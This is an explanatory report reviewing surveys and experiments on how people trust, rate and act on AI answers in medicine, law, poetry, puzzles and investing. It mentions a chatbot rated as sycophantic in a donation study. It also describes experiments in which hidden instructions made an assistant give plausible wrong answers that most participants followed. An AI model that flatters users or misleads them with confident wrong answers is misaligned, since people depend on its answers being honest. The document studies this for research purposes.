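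The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember what they do and tend to give socially desirable answers. Respondents probably overstate how often they open sources, since responsible readers are supposed to do so. People also click for reasons other than checking. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% do so because they want more detail, though they are more likely than users of search or social media to say that they want to verify the news. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, so they rely on the chatbot for some of their checking.

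In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. (Separately, 66% of all respondents said they use AI with some regularity.) The true share of employees who have relied on unchecked output may well be higher, since few people like telling a researcher that they hand in work they haven't read. Some 57% of employees also said they hide their use of AI and present its work as their own, and probably not all of them were frank with the survey.

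Still, the figure doesn't show how often people skip the check or what is at stake when they do. It may include both an employee who lets a chatbot tidy up a lunch invitation and one who forwards an unread contract. Relying on unchecked output is overreliance only if the output is wrong, and checking everything would waste much of the time that AI saves. The share who reported mistakes, 56%, is closer to a measure of harm, but it reflects only mistakes that employees noticed and blamed on AI. Some of the other mistakes presumably reached colleagues, and office workers in another survey described having to fix such "workslop".

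KPMG helped pay for the research and sells advice on trustworthy AI, so it has an interest in finding that companies need more of that advice. The university team reports that it worked independently. The age of the data is a bigger limitation, because the interviews ended in January 2025 and both the tools and people's experience of them have changed a great deal since then.

### Why surveys can't show whether trust is deserved

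None of these surveys can establish whether people trust AI too much or too little, because nobody checked the answers the respondents received. Comparing the 75% who trust AI's factual answers with a model's score on a test of facts would not show whether people are well calibrated, because the 75% is a share of people and the test score is a share of answers.

Even if a survey recorded every answer a person accepted, researchers would need to know which answers were right to judge how well that person tells right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two readers each accept 75 of them. The first accepts 75 right answers and no wrong ones. The second accepts 60 right answers and 15 wrong ones, or three-quarters of each kind, which is no better than choosing at random. Their trust looks identical, even though the first reader discriminates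 very well and the second not at all.

People's reports of errors don't reliably measure how accurate chatbots are. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. They can't report errors they missed, and some may be counting accurate news they didn't believe. A rise in the figure could mean that chatbots had become worse or that readers had become more careful. Many people also doubt their own judgment, and only 37% of AP-NORC's respondents said it was easy to know whether information is true.

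Stated distrust may not protect people much either, since in some experiments those who distrusted AI advice were influenced by it anyway.

The Reuters Institute's nine-country survey included a test of 52 true-or-false items about AI. According to fg-zettelkasten, people who scored higher were more aware of AI systems. After the researchers controlled for that awareness, higher scorers used and trusted AI slightly less, apparently because they knew more about its limitations. This hints that some people trust AI partly because they don't know how it fails. But a person who knows that chatbots invent facts may still not recognise an invented one, and someone who trusts every answer a little less will also reject more correct ones.

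## Experiments in which people rate finished work

Survey respondents have each read different chatbot answers, and nobody knows how many of those answers were right. In an experiment, researchers choose the texts, so they can show everyone the same ones, hide or invent the authors, and ask experts to check the content. Accounts of these experiments often merge three separate questions: whether people can tell who wrote a text, whether they like it, and whether they can tell if it is right. The man on warfarin might see at once that a chatbot wrote the reassuring answer and find it rather cold, but still not realize that it is wrong.

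### Medical answers from doctors and GPT-3

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) examined all three questions in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a later version of which appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They collected 150 patient questions and the doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to patients. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed", which a lay reader could easily mistake for sensible caution.

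Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, giving 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". The 56% of answers that received at least 10 out of 12 points counted as high accuracy, and the rest as low accuracy. The researchers then picked 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 answers written by doctors. About 300 people recruited online took part, roughly 100 in each of three experiments, and each person read ten questions with one answer apiece.

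In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, which is close to chance. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Raters in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, a 2025 study, did about as well as chance when sorting texts into five mixtures of human and AI writing, getting 19% right. University markers have also missed AI-written exam scripts.

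In the second experiment, participants rated the answers without being told anything about the source. All the ratings below use a scale of 1 to 5, except the first one.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
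| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood it | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ reliably between any of the three.

The last two columns bear most directly on whether people can tell good AI work from bad. Participants preferred the accurate answers in every row, but no difference was large enough to rule out chance. With about 300 ratings of each kind, the experiment could have missed a weak ability to tell them apart. Even if the differences are real, they wouldn't help readers much. Suppose a reader sees equal numbers of high- and low-accuracy answers and calls them valid at the rates in the table. He would accept 95% of the high-accuracy answers and reject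 13% of the low-accuracy ones, so he would be right 54% of the time.

These findings depend on the physicians' sorting, which has two weaknesses. First, an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" scored 9 and counted as low accuracy, although no physician had called it inaccurate. "Maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the situation. Second, the physicians knew that an AI had written everything they were sorting.

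Shekar and colleagues tested whether knowing the source affected the ratings. Three of the original physicians, again knowing the source, also scored the doctors' answers. They rated the doctors' answers 8.12 out of 9 for accuracy and GPT-3's 7.00. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, rated the doctors' answers 8.24 and GPT-3's 8.11, a difference that could be chance. Both groups scored the doctors' answers about the same, so the second group wasn't simply more lenient.

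The first physicians may have been prejudiced against AI, in which case some "low-accuracy" answers were fine and the lay participants were right to like them. Or knowing the source may have made these physicians check more carefully and find mistakes that the others missed. The results fit both explanations, so the study's evidence that lay people overtrust inaccurate answers is weaker than its title implies.

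*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* also claims, in the published version's summary on MIT Media Lab's site, that low-accuracy answers would lead people to "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention". Participants' intention to seek medical attention averaged 3.66 after those answers and 3.42 after the doctors' answers, a difference that again could be due to chance. The physicians had not been asked whether a visit would be unnecessary.

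Shekar and colleagues compared GPT-3's answers with short replies that HealthTap's doctors wrote to strangers, so the comparison doesn't show that people prefer GPT-3 to their own doctor. Some of the doctors' replies were careless. One reply about how to tape a footballer's fingers ran several sentences together and misspelled "circulation". Another began by repeating the patient's question. GPT-3's answers were about as short but much tidier. Shekar and colleagues also point out that a patient's own doctor can ask follow-up questions.

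They expect the findings to hold for newer models because those still make things up. That seems too confident. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so a reader who accepts nearly everything will be misled less often. Answers from GPT-3 can't show whether the remaining mistakes are easier or harder to spot.

### Legal advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, used a newer model, GPT-4o. They wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4o and specialist lawyers answer each in a paragraph. In the first of three experiments, 100 people living in the UK rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Those who didn't know the source gave GPT-4o 7.23 on average and the lawyers 6.74. In the second experiment, 78 new participants gave GPT-4o 7.08 and the lawyers 6.82.

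A third group, of 110 people, tried to say who had written each piece. Given one answer by a lawyer and one by GPT-4o, they would on average have correctly told which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This ability is slight, although the paper's subtitle says lay people "can distinguish" language models from lawyers.

Ease of reading doesn't obviously explain why people preferred GPT-4o's advice. It was shorter than the lawyers' advice (124 words on average against 170), but harder to read by a standard readability formula (72 against 57, where 60 means "very difficult"). Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. If so, signalling theory explains the result better than processing fluency, because dense legal prose sounds like the work of someone with legal training. But readability formulas don't measure how well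 an answer is organised, and GPT-4o may have organised its answers better than the lawyers, whose work was not edited.

Nobody checked whether the advice was correct. Schneiders and colleagues considered correctness irrelevant to their purpose, but it matters for judging whether the participants' preference was a mistake. In one case, a homeowner complained that the council had rejected the colour and material of a new fence. The lawyer wrote that the general planning rules limit a fence's height, not its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas. GPT-4o advised the homeowner to comply with the council. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner outside those places who followed this advice would have given up a fence he was entitled to build.

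In another case, someone's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer presumed this meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which it is an offence to break a traffic order for a particular road. GPT-4o repeated the garbled title and explained an offence of causing unnecessary obstruction. Each participant saw only one of the replies, so most lay readers couldn't have known that the two described different offences.

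### Poetry and fiction

The nearest thing to an independent check on a poem is the judgment of trained readers, because a poem can't be wrong in the way that advice about a fence can. Their judgment is more persuasive when they agree with one another.

The philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet such as Shakespeare or Emily Dickinson and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*, reports that participants were more likely to attribute the AI poems to a human, and that the five poems they thought least likely to be human were all by real poets. In a second experiment with 696 people, those who did not know who wrote the poems rated the AI poems more favourably.

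Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputes the title of Porter and Machery's paper, "AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry". In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), he argues that the poems are easy to tell apart. He proposes a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies about 88% of the ChatGPT poems and about 88% of the human ones. Davis devised it after looking at these poems, which inflates its accuracy, but it also correctly classifies 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology as human. The poems therefore contained clues to authorship, but readers missed them or used the wrong ones.

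Most of the participants knew little about poetry. Davis notes that 90% read it a few times a year or less, and 67% were not at all familiar with the poet they were assigned. But those who reported more experience did no better. When explaining their guesses, participants used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. Porter and Machery suggest that participants expected to like human poetry more, found the AI poems easier to understand, and concluded that a human must have written the ones they liked.

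Davis thinks the real Whitman poem he discusses is incomparably better than its imitation, but he allows that preferring "the cheery, shallow AI poem may be perfectly reasonable". Ordinary readers disagreed with critics long before AI could write verse. Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students unsigned poems, and many praised bombast by Alfred Noyes and disliked a sonnet by John Donne.

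In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared how trained writers and lay readers judge human and AI writing. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 readers with college degrees but no special training then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

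The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They report their results as odds ratios, which make the preferences sound stronger than they were. When trained writers compared the fine-tuned passages with human ones, they chose the AI passage as better written 58% of the time. The odds are therefore 58 ÷ 42 = 1.38 for the AI passage and 42 ÷ 58 = 0.72 for the human one, and the ratio between them is about 1.9, close to the reported 1.87. The percentages for the AI models that had only instructions come from reversing this calculation on the other odds ratios.

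| Chose the AI passage as better written | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| Other college-educated readers | about 57% | 70% |

The paper describes the trained writers' original preference for human work as up to eightfold, but they chose the human passage less than three times as often as the AI passage.

Trained writers and other readers disagreed about ordinary AI prose, but both groups preferred the fine-tuned kind. The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the other readers did. On a scale where 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement, the trained writers' agreement about quality was 0.41 for the ordinary AI passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among the other readers. The other readers' overall preference for AI was modest, and their individual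 tastes differed widely.

The trained writers may have preferred human work partly because they were reacting to the familiar style of AI text, so their preference isn't clear evidence that trained readers recognise good writing and others don't. The more confidently an AI detector flagged an ordinary AI passage, the less they liked it, and an excess of clichés explained part of this. Fine-tuning removed most of these traces. The detector flagged 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the trained writers' preference for human work disappeared. Fine-tuning probably both improved the writing and removed the clue they were using, since clichés are a sign of AI text as well as a fault in any prose.

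Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. Like the writers in the experiment, these readers judged unlabeled passages.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes how expert writers reacted when they learned that they had preferred an AI's work. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing. Some questioned the criteria they had used, and some came to value writing more for its process and intention than for its aesthetic quality.

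### What an AI label changes

In their second experiment, Porter and Machery told some participants that a human had written the poems and told others that an AI had, sometimes falsely. People who believed the poems came from an AI gave lower ratings on 13 of 14 qualities, including beauty and originality, whether the poems were by ChatGPT or Shakespeare. Readers given no label preferred ChatGPT's poems.

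These results are consistent, because a rating depends on what people think of both the text and its source. Without a label, people are bad at guessing the source, so their opinion of AI barely affects how they compare two texts, and they tend to prefer the clearer one. With a label, that opinion affects the rating more. In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants saw a randomly chosen label above the medical answers, so the influence of the text can be compared with that of its supposed source. The table gives the average trustworthiness ratings from this experiment and the unlabelled one.

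| | No label | "Doctor" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 3.85 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| High-accuracy AI answers | 4.26 | 4.55 | 4.10 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 4.06 | 4.09 | 3.93 |

Without labels, the accurate AI answers scored 0.41 points higher than the doctors' answers. With truthful labels, the AI answers scored 4.10 and the doctors' 4.15. The same AI answers scored highest of all when participants thought a doctor had written them. Each labelled figure comes from only about a third of 100 participants, and the labels had little effect on other ratings, such as whether an answer was valid. But in the legal experiment, GPT-4o's lead was also smaller among participants who knew the sources (0.12 points instead of 0.49). The labels seem to have raised the lawyers' ratings (7.30 instead of 6.74) without lowering GPT-4o's (7.42 instead of 7.23), although different people gave the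 two sets of ratings.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested the effect of the label alone by keeping the text the same. ChatGPT drafted answers to four medical questions, on subjects such as quitting smoking and colonoscopies, and a physician edited and checked them. Participants were told that the answers came from a physician, an AI, or an AI with a physician's help. The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the second had 1,230, all from the UK.

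In both studies, people found the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI had been involved, even with a physician's supervision. In the second study, they were also less willing to follow it. The label didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand. The effects were small. In the first study, reliability ratings differed by 0.28 standard deviations between the physician and AI labels. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person who saw the physician label would rate the advice more reliable than one who saw the AI label about 58% of the time.

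At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so in both the physician and the AI groups. Saving a link takes little effort and could reflect curiosity, but the result suggests that lower ratings don't necessarily keep people away from a chatbot.

A newer experiment produced much the same result. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) gave 1,502 US adults advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. For two scenarios, about cholesterol and chest pain, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse at 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse at 3.13 and ChatGPT at 3.21. Describing the AI as a medical specialist therefore didn't raise its rating. People more sceptical of doctors, however, saw the AI nurse as more competent.

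Credibility ratings depended about as much on whether the advice matched common sense as on who gave it. All the advice was accurate by design, but some was counterintuitive, such as treating a patient's chest discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Counterintuitive advice averaged 3.12 for credibility and intuitive advice 3.46, and the gap was wider for chest pain than for cholesterol. Rating the reflux advice lower may be prudent, since a mistake about chest pain can kill. But people who judge advice by whether it sounds right will reject some correct answers and accept wrong ones that match their expectations. On this evidence, a label can make readers more cautious without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

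People also have to notice a label for it to affect them. Landrum and colleagues removed participants who couldn't identify the source they had been shown, and in their second study Reis and colleagues excluded the 9.4% who got it wrong. A small notice on a website would probably have less effect than the labels in these experiments. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues tested a subtler cue by showing 606 people encyclopaedia-style texts in ChatGPT's interface, in Wikipedia's or as plain text. The interface did not affect how credible participants found the texts. They rated texts by ChatGPT and by Wikipedia's human authors as equally credible, and found ChatGPT's clearer. Neither kind contained major errors, so participants were not wrong to rate them equally.

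Reis and colleagues call the lower ratings an "anti-AI bias" to be counteracted. That label would be justified if people knew the two sources were equally reliable, but none of these experiments told participants how often either source was right. A reader who can't check advice has good reason to consider its source, and trusting a licensed physician more than an unfamiliar chatbot is sensible if the physician is more often right. Rating the AI lower is a mistake when it is at least as reliable as the physician, which will depend on the model and the question.

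In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a 2025 study, licensed mental health clinicians also gave higher ratings to psychological advice they believed an expert had written, though they guessed at about chance level whether it came from an expert or an AI. Their belief about who wrote the advice may have raised their ratings, or they may have credited it to an expert because they liked it, as Porter and Machery think readers did with the poems.

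### Judging people who use AI

Disclosure also affects how people judge those who use AI. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and others did. In their poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), people rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that people have less trust in those who disclose using AI than in those who don't.

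In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues report an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer with or without AI. Those who thought the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

The lower rating may be fair, since code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if a machine may have written most of it. But that doesn't justify penalising women or older engineers more heavily. It also doesn't easily explain the results of *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if told that the physician used AI, even if only for administration. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from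 3.61 points to 3.32 when the AI did administrative work and to 3.16 when it helped with diagnosis.

The size of the penalty depends on the task. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people objected far less to using AI for code or schedules than for tasks that maintain personal relationships, where they took it as a sign that the user cared less. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that the penalty in the hiring research disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI. AI users even seemed slightly better qualified for that task. People who often used AI were less likely to think other users lazy.

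The penalty may therefore shrink as AI use spreads. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study from October 2026, argues that people can infer less about a worker from AI use once it is standard practice, and that colleagues also respond to what the AI-assisted work achieves. Until then, employees have a reason to hide their use of AI, and more than half of those in the Melbourne and KPMG survey said they did. Their colleagues then judge the work without being told that AI was used.

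## Experiments in which people act on AI answers

People can rate an answer without having to act on it. In the study by Reis and colleagues, people thought less of medical advice if they believed an AI had given it, but they saved the link to its supposed source just as often as when they believed the advice came from a physician. To find out what people do with AI answers, researchers have to let them submit an answer, invest money or choose a treatment, and then score the result. Scoring usually requires a known right answer, so many of these experiments use puzzles, trivia or invented cases.

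### Cognitive surrender

For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

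Some participants had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. They could use or ignore it, and typed in their own answers. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Of the 359 participants in Study 1, 238 had access to the assistant and 121 worked without it.

| Study 1 | Puzzles solved |
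|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| Assistant gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

The last two rows include the puzzles, nearly half of the total, on which people never opened the chat. When people did consult the assistant, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they were somewhat better than chance at telling the two apart. At these rates, someone who saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers would make the correct choice only 56% of the time, about the same as the lay readers of GPT-3's medical answers. Those readers had no easy way to check an answer, whereas anyone can check the ball-and-bat puzzle by adding a 10-cent ball to a $1.10 bat and getting $1.20.

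The 79.8% rate at which people followed wrong advice overstates how often the assistant misled them, because many would have given the same wrong answer anyway. If the puzzles on which people opened the chat were no harder for them than the others, they would have solved about 46 in every 100 on their own. With wrong advice they solved at most 20, since they followed it on the other 80. The advice therefore cut the number of right answers by about 26, roughly a third of the 80 on which they followed it. On the rest of those 80, they would probably have been wrong without any help.

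Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed its advice 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. They rejected the advice and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, they rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong.

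These labels describe how people thought, but they are inferred from people's answers. Someone who studied the assistant's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, and someone who had already solved the puzzle and opened the chat out of curiosity counts as having offloaded. The experiments show that people adopted wrong answers they could have checked, but they are much weaker evidence of how little people thought before doing so.

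Shaw and Nave also propose that AI is a "System 3", alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologists often call Systems 1 and 2. Wharton Executive Education (2026) tells managers that this third system now influences decisions as much as the other two. The experiments can't support anything so broad, because no participant got the same wrong answers from another person or a printed answer key. The results may just show how people treat any adviser they expect to be right.

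Participants with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Part of this rise was justified, because the assistant was right about half the time and helped people solve about 51% of the puzzles, 5 points more than those who worked alone. If the ratings are read as percentages, overconfidence grew from about 20 points to about 26. Confidence also didn't fall reliably among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant.

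In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, the time limit reduced the share who solved it from 46.9% to 32.6%. Hurried participants who used the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right, far more than unhurried participants solved alone, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried participants as a whole had little time to check the assistant's advice, and they followed it at least as often when it was wrong (72.3%) as when it was right (67.4%).

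### Paying people to be right

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave paid about half of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they weren't just more suspicious of all advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, they would make the correct choice about 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the other group.

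That is a real improvement in telling right advice from wrong. The study can't show whether the money or the feedback produced it, because everyone who got one also got the other. Even these participants followed 58% of the wrong advice, although the feedback let them see that the assistant was unreliable.

| Study 3: puzzles solved | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
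| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback helped most when people worked alone. As a result, wrong advice lowered the motivated group's score by about 19 points, compared with 12 points for the others. People who are trying hard solve more puzzles by themselves, so they have more right answers to lose. However, the first column comes from only one puzzle per person, so these differences are rough.

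### When following the AI pays

Whether access to an AI helps on average depends on how often it is right. Let *p* be the share of its answers that are right, and suppose that people consult and follow it as they did in Study 1. They then solve 71.0% of the puzzles when it is right and 31.5% when it is wrong. Access raises their average accuracy if:

*71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8*

*39.5p > 14.3*

*p > 0.36*

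An assistant that is right more than about 36% of the time therefore leaves these people better off, even though they follow most of its mistakes. The break-even point is low because they were wrong more than half the time on their own. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that performs better can be the best policy. Participants didn't know that hidden instructions made GPT-4o fail on half the puzzles, and they had some reason to expect an ordinary chatbot to do well.

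If the assistant were right 95% of the time, people using it the same way would average 69%, while someone who copied every answer without reading the puzzle would score 95%. Most of the errors would then come from people who didn't ask, or who asked and overruled a correct answer. Describing the problem as surrender to AI can lead people to overlook these mistakes, which lower scores more as models improve.

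The calculation assumes that people would use the AI the same way if its reliability changed, which is unlikely. They would probably consult a better assistant more often and check it less. For someone who always follows the AI, the break-even point is the share of questions that person would get right alone. It would be 46% for the average participant in Study 1 and 90% for an expert who solves nine problems in ten. Given how people used the assistant in Study 3, the break-even point there was about 31% without pay and feedback and 53% with them. An expert who checks the AI's answers and keeps the good ones can also do better than one who copies or ignores them all.

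Average accuracy also weights every mistake equally. A wrong answer to a puzzle costs at most a few cents, but one bad answer about ibuprofen could harm the man on warfarin more than twenty good answers about his back helped him.

### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined to answer, though declining is often the best choice outside a laboratory. The man on warfarin, for example, can leave the tablets in the drawer until the pharmacy opens. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

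Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. These details rarely appear in online text, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

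In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. The model had failed to reply to about one request in ten, so Study 1b used recordings of its wrong answers. In that study, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

Study 2 also asked for confidence ratings. Without AI and with no money at stake, people got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy on average. With AI, they got 10% right and rated their confidence at 75.9. They answered more questions than the group without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to give up answers that they knew or could have guessed.

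In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those in Study 3 got a reminder of this before every question. In the table, wrong answers are the remainder after the other two columns.

| Study 3 | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
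| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At these rates, a person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Money made people more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 and got somewhat more right, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered a prediction that money would make people more willing to say "I don't know", but that this effect would be smaller when AI was available. None of the three studies supported this. In Study 3, money raised the share of questions that people declined by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with AI reducing the effect of money by up to about 11 points. The studies therefore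 leave open whether AI weakens the effect of incentives.

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared beside each question without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in search results. With no money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. People therefore stop saying "I don't know" even when they haven't chosen to ask the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But whether it was sensible depends on what participants could have known beforehand, and they didn't know the AI would fail these questions. Stronger models often answered the same questions correctly. In the sample answers printed in the paper, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all failed the question about Monica's vehicle, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash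 gave acceptable answers to the other five, according to the paper's marking key.

Someone who copied either of those two models would have got 83% right, compared with 28% for people working alone. They would have had little reason to decline to answer, and a confidence of 76 would have been slightly too low. The participants' mistake was to assume that an unfamiliar model was a good one, and they could not tell from its answers that it wasn't. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, they would see far fewer errors but would probably accept most of the ones they saw.

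### Investment advice and distrust of AI

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, studied people who would rather not get advice from an AI. Antipov (2026) describes their three experiments, with more than 1,250 people, in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount they invested.

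Participants changed their investments about as much after advice from the AI as after advice from a human. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's advice did not influence them any less. Kappes and Musso suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether specific advice seems useful.

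A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two investing experiments, one with 138 people and 32 rounds, the other with 578 people and 26 rounds, so participants had many chances to ignore the AI. Nobody tested whether the advice was any good, so the results are evidence that people relied on it but can't show that they relied on it too much. Musso, in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, starts from the observation that people make poor financial judgments and that advice can help. If the advice was sound, people who disliked AI were right to follow it anyway.

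In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, people who trusted AI more consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong answers. One possible reason for the difference is that Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, when people who had just relied on the assistant may have been inclined to say they trusted it. Another is that a sceptic can check the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, whereas an investor can't know which fund will do well.

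The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* reports a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) which found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but rate AI advice just as highly when they only have to judge it. Musso and Kappes's participants also preferred human advisers, but this preference made little difference once they had received the advice. Choosing an adviser and weighing advice already received may be different decisions.

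People can also trust an adviser without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without any discussion. They rated the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree. Donations did not differ on average between the three groups. The averages could hide people moving in opposite directions, and people may already know how much they want to give to charity. Still, predictions based only on the trust ratings would have been wrong here, as in the investment experiments.

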